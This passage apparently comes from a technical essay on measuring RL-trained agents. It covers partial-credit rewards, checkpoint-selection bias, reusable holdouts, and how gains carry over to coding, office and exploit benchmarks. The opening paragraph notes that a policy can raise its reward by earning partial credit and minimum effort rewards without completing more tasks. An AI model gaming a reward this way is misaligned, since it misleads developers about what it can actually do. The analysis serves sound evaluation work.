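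Training and held-out curves are comparable only if they measure the same thing. In their office-work run, Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit for each completed requirement, plus a minimum reward for weak attempts that made tool calls and ended normally. In a trial with four attempts per task, 82.7% of tasks gave some reward, but only 16.8% produced a full success. Average reward could therefore rise substantially as the policy learned to earn partial credit and minimum rewards without fully completing more tasks. Plotting the share of full successes for both training and held-out tasks avoids this problem.

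Training curves can also fail to show an improvement. Over the first 70 steps, FC-SWE's first-attempt success rate on its training tasks was 0.7 points below GRPO's, but Liufu and colleagues later measured FC-SWE 2.9 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Counting the second attempt put FC-SWE 9.9 points ahead in training, but that comparison favours FC-SWE because GRPO made only one attempt per rollout.

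### Choosing the checkpoint

A training run produces dozens of checkpoints whose scores go up and down. If the developer tests them all on the benchmark and reports the best score, that score is too high even when no task has leaked. For example, if ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above the true value on average.

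FC-SWE shows a mild form of this problem. Liufu and colleagues trained on 4,518 tasks from ten repositories, none of which appears in SWE-bench Verified. Their training curves run to step 84, but they report the policy from step 67, which they chose for its performance on several validation sets. One of those sets was a fixed group of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the headline score covers all 500 tasks, including those 100.

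The choice probably inflated the overall score only slightly. If it raised the score on the 100 tasks by the full 4.6 points, the score on all 500 would rise by about 0.9, and the other validation sets dilute the effect further. An effect that small can't explain the 13.8-point gain over the untrained model. It matters more for the 2.9-point lead over GRPO, though most of the bias cancels if the GRPO checkpoint was selected the same way. Reporting the score on the other 400 tasks would easily remove the direct overlap, though those tasks still come from the same projects as the 100.

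Ma and colleagues chose the best of many checkpoints by their scores on the held-out tasks themselves, which puts no such limit on the bias. Normann and colleagues avoided this bias by making every choice on generated machines and running the final benchmark only afterwards. Mehta and colleagues went further in their coding run by committing in advance to the last checkpoint and tuning no settings on any benchmark. That removes selection bias completely, but it would have worked badly for a run like the office one, where extra passes over the tasks made the policy worse. A validation set with its own repositories allows early stopping without using the final test.

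### Using one holdout many times

Even a secret test set wears out if the same team returns to it after every experiment and keeps whatever raised the score.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit this. The analyst can look freely at one set of data, while an algorithm keeps a second set hidden. The algorithm scores each model the analyst submits on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the score on the open set, so the analyst learns only that this score was accurate. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the score on the hidden set with a little random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which the analyst needs new data.

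Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a policy scores 48% on the open set and 46.5% on the guarded set, the method reports 48%. If the scores are 48% and 39%, it reports a score near 39%, and the allowance shrinks. Small random changes to the threshold and the reported scores keep the analyst from working out the guarded scores by submitting slightly different versions. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with random labels, where no classifier can truly beat 50%. Reusing an ordinary holdout to choose features produced an apparent accuracy above 60%, and the guarded holdout prevented this.

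The method doesn't fit coding benchmarks neatly. Its guarantees assume thousands of independent examples, and a set with an effective size of 69 tasks is far too small. The open set would also have to be a second group of unseen repositories. A policy nearly always scores higher on its training tasks, so if those were the open set, every question would use up some of the allowance.

A team can still use a cruder version of this idea. It can do its daily work on an open validation set, use the guarded test set only to check whether a result holds to within a few points, and log every query. An outside evaluator can also withhold results for individual tasks. Publishing the number of queries with the final score would let readers judge how much repeated use has weakened the test set, but very few papers do this.

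Monitoring a public benchmark during training is a weak form of the same reuse. Xiaomi tracked DeepSWE throughout the training of MiMo-V2.6 and plotted the score against the amount spent. This helps show whether a run is working, but it makes the benchmark a less independent test than one used only at the end.

### How much carried over in practice

Over that run, the DeepSWE score of Xiaomi's larger model rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. *MiMo-V2.6* also describes an experiment in which Xiaomi trained the policy in four simple harnesses (the software around the model) and tested it on DeepSWE in those four and three unseen ones. The average score in the unseen harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap with the training harnesses narrowed. This is good evidence that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of its tools. Because all seven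 harnesses used the same DeepSWE tasks, the experiment tests transfer to new harnesses but does not isolate transfer to new repositories.

The security results are less consistent. The table lists Xiaomi's previous large model, its two new models, and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark and task | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
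| CyberGym: trigger a known vulnerability | 40.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro: reproduce complex vulnerabilities from bug reports | 17.7 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench: get through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 47.9 | 25.3 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym: develop an exploit, beyond causing a crash | 0.2 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 30.3 |

The larger model gains 54 points on CyberGym, whose task closely resembles the training task, but less than 18 on ExploitGym. Distance from training may not explain all of this difference, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5 on ExploitBench but only 30.3 on ExploitGym. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reaches 84% of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SEC Bench Pro and about 60% on each of the two exploit benchmarks. After this rough adjustment for difficulty, the drop from reproducing bugs to exploiting them remains, but the apparent drop from ExploitBench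 to ExploitGym disappears.

The two new models score about the same on CyberGym, but the larger one scores almost twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Training seems to have brought both models close to the ceiling on the practised task without making them equally good at related tasks.

These figures compare two generations of models that differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't account for all of the gains. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym's flawed environments with the method behind its training reward, so that score is a poor independent check. Reinforcement learning still raised security scores. Both new models improved on Xiaomi's own cybersecurity benchmark during training, and the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 31.3% to 47.0% on a benchmark with the same kinds of tasks as its training set.

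The coding run by Mehta and colleagues is the cleanest measurement of transfer between agent benchmarks. The team works at Surge AI, which built the 1,700 training tasks. Hidden tests or graders checked each solution, and the reward was the share of checks passed, or zero if the patch broke any existing behaviour covered by tests. Training made one pass through the tasks. The table omits the earlier edition of Terminal-Bench 4, which has most of the same tasks.

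| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE, against their own baseline | 113 | 26.5% | 43.4% | 16.8 | 4.4 to 28.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

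All five gains are positive, and a pooled test indicates they are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The largest gain is the least certain because it reflects only four more solved tasks. The policy had not trained in the harnesses used for SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and three of the benchmarks were released after the team had collected its training data. The intervals do not account for tasks that share a repository, which tends to make the SWE-Bench Pro interval too narrow. They also treat the before and after runs as independent samples, which tends to make all five intervals too wide. There was only one training run, and there are no scores on held-out tasks similar to the training tasks. The results therefore show that a good deal of improvement carried over to these benchmarks, but not what share of the total gain carried over.

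The office-work run does allow that comparison. Mehta and colleagues held out 40 tasks of the same kind as the training tasks and also tested five outside benchmarks. The score on the 40 tasks rose by 17.5 points, from 4 solved to 11. The outside gains were 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.3 and 3.5 on two tests of tool use, and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, an average of 5.4. That average is less than a third of the gain on the 40 tasks, but the 17.5 points represent only seven more solved tasks, so the true share could be quite different. The biggest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools.

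Even so, both software benchmarks improved, though the training contained no software engineering. The policy ran formal tests in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, up from 37.5%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work. The minimum reward for effort may also have taught it to finish more often. The cause remains unclear because Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without that reward, and the policy had been trained to imitate a stronger model before the reinforcement learning.

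*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, 2026) found less transfer. It compared many open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one subject at a time. Gains were substantial on tasks like the training data, but generalized inconsistently and could vanish on tasks that needed a different kind of reasoning. The two findings are compatible if what transfers is working habits, such as rereading the instructions and testing before submitting. Those habits help on long agent tasks, whether the product is a spreadsheet or a patch, but may not help in a subject that needs a different kind of reasoning.
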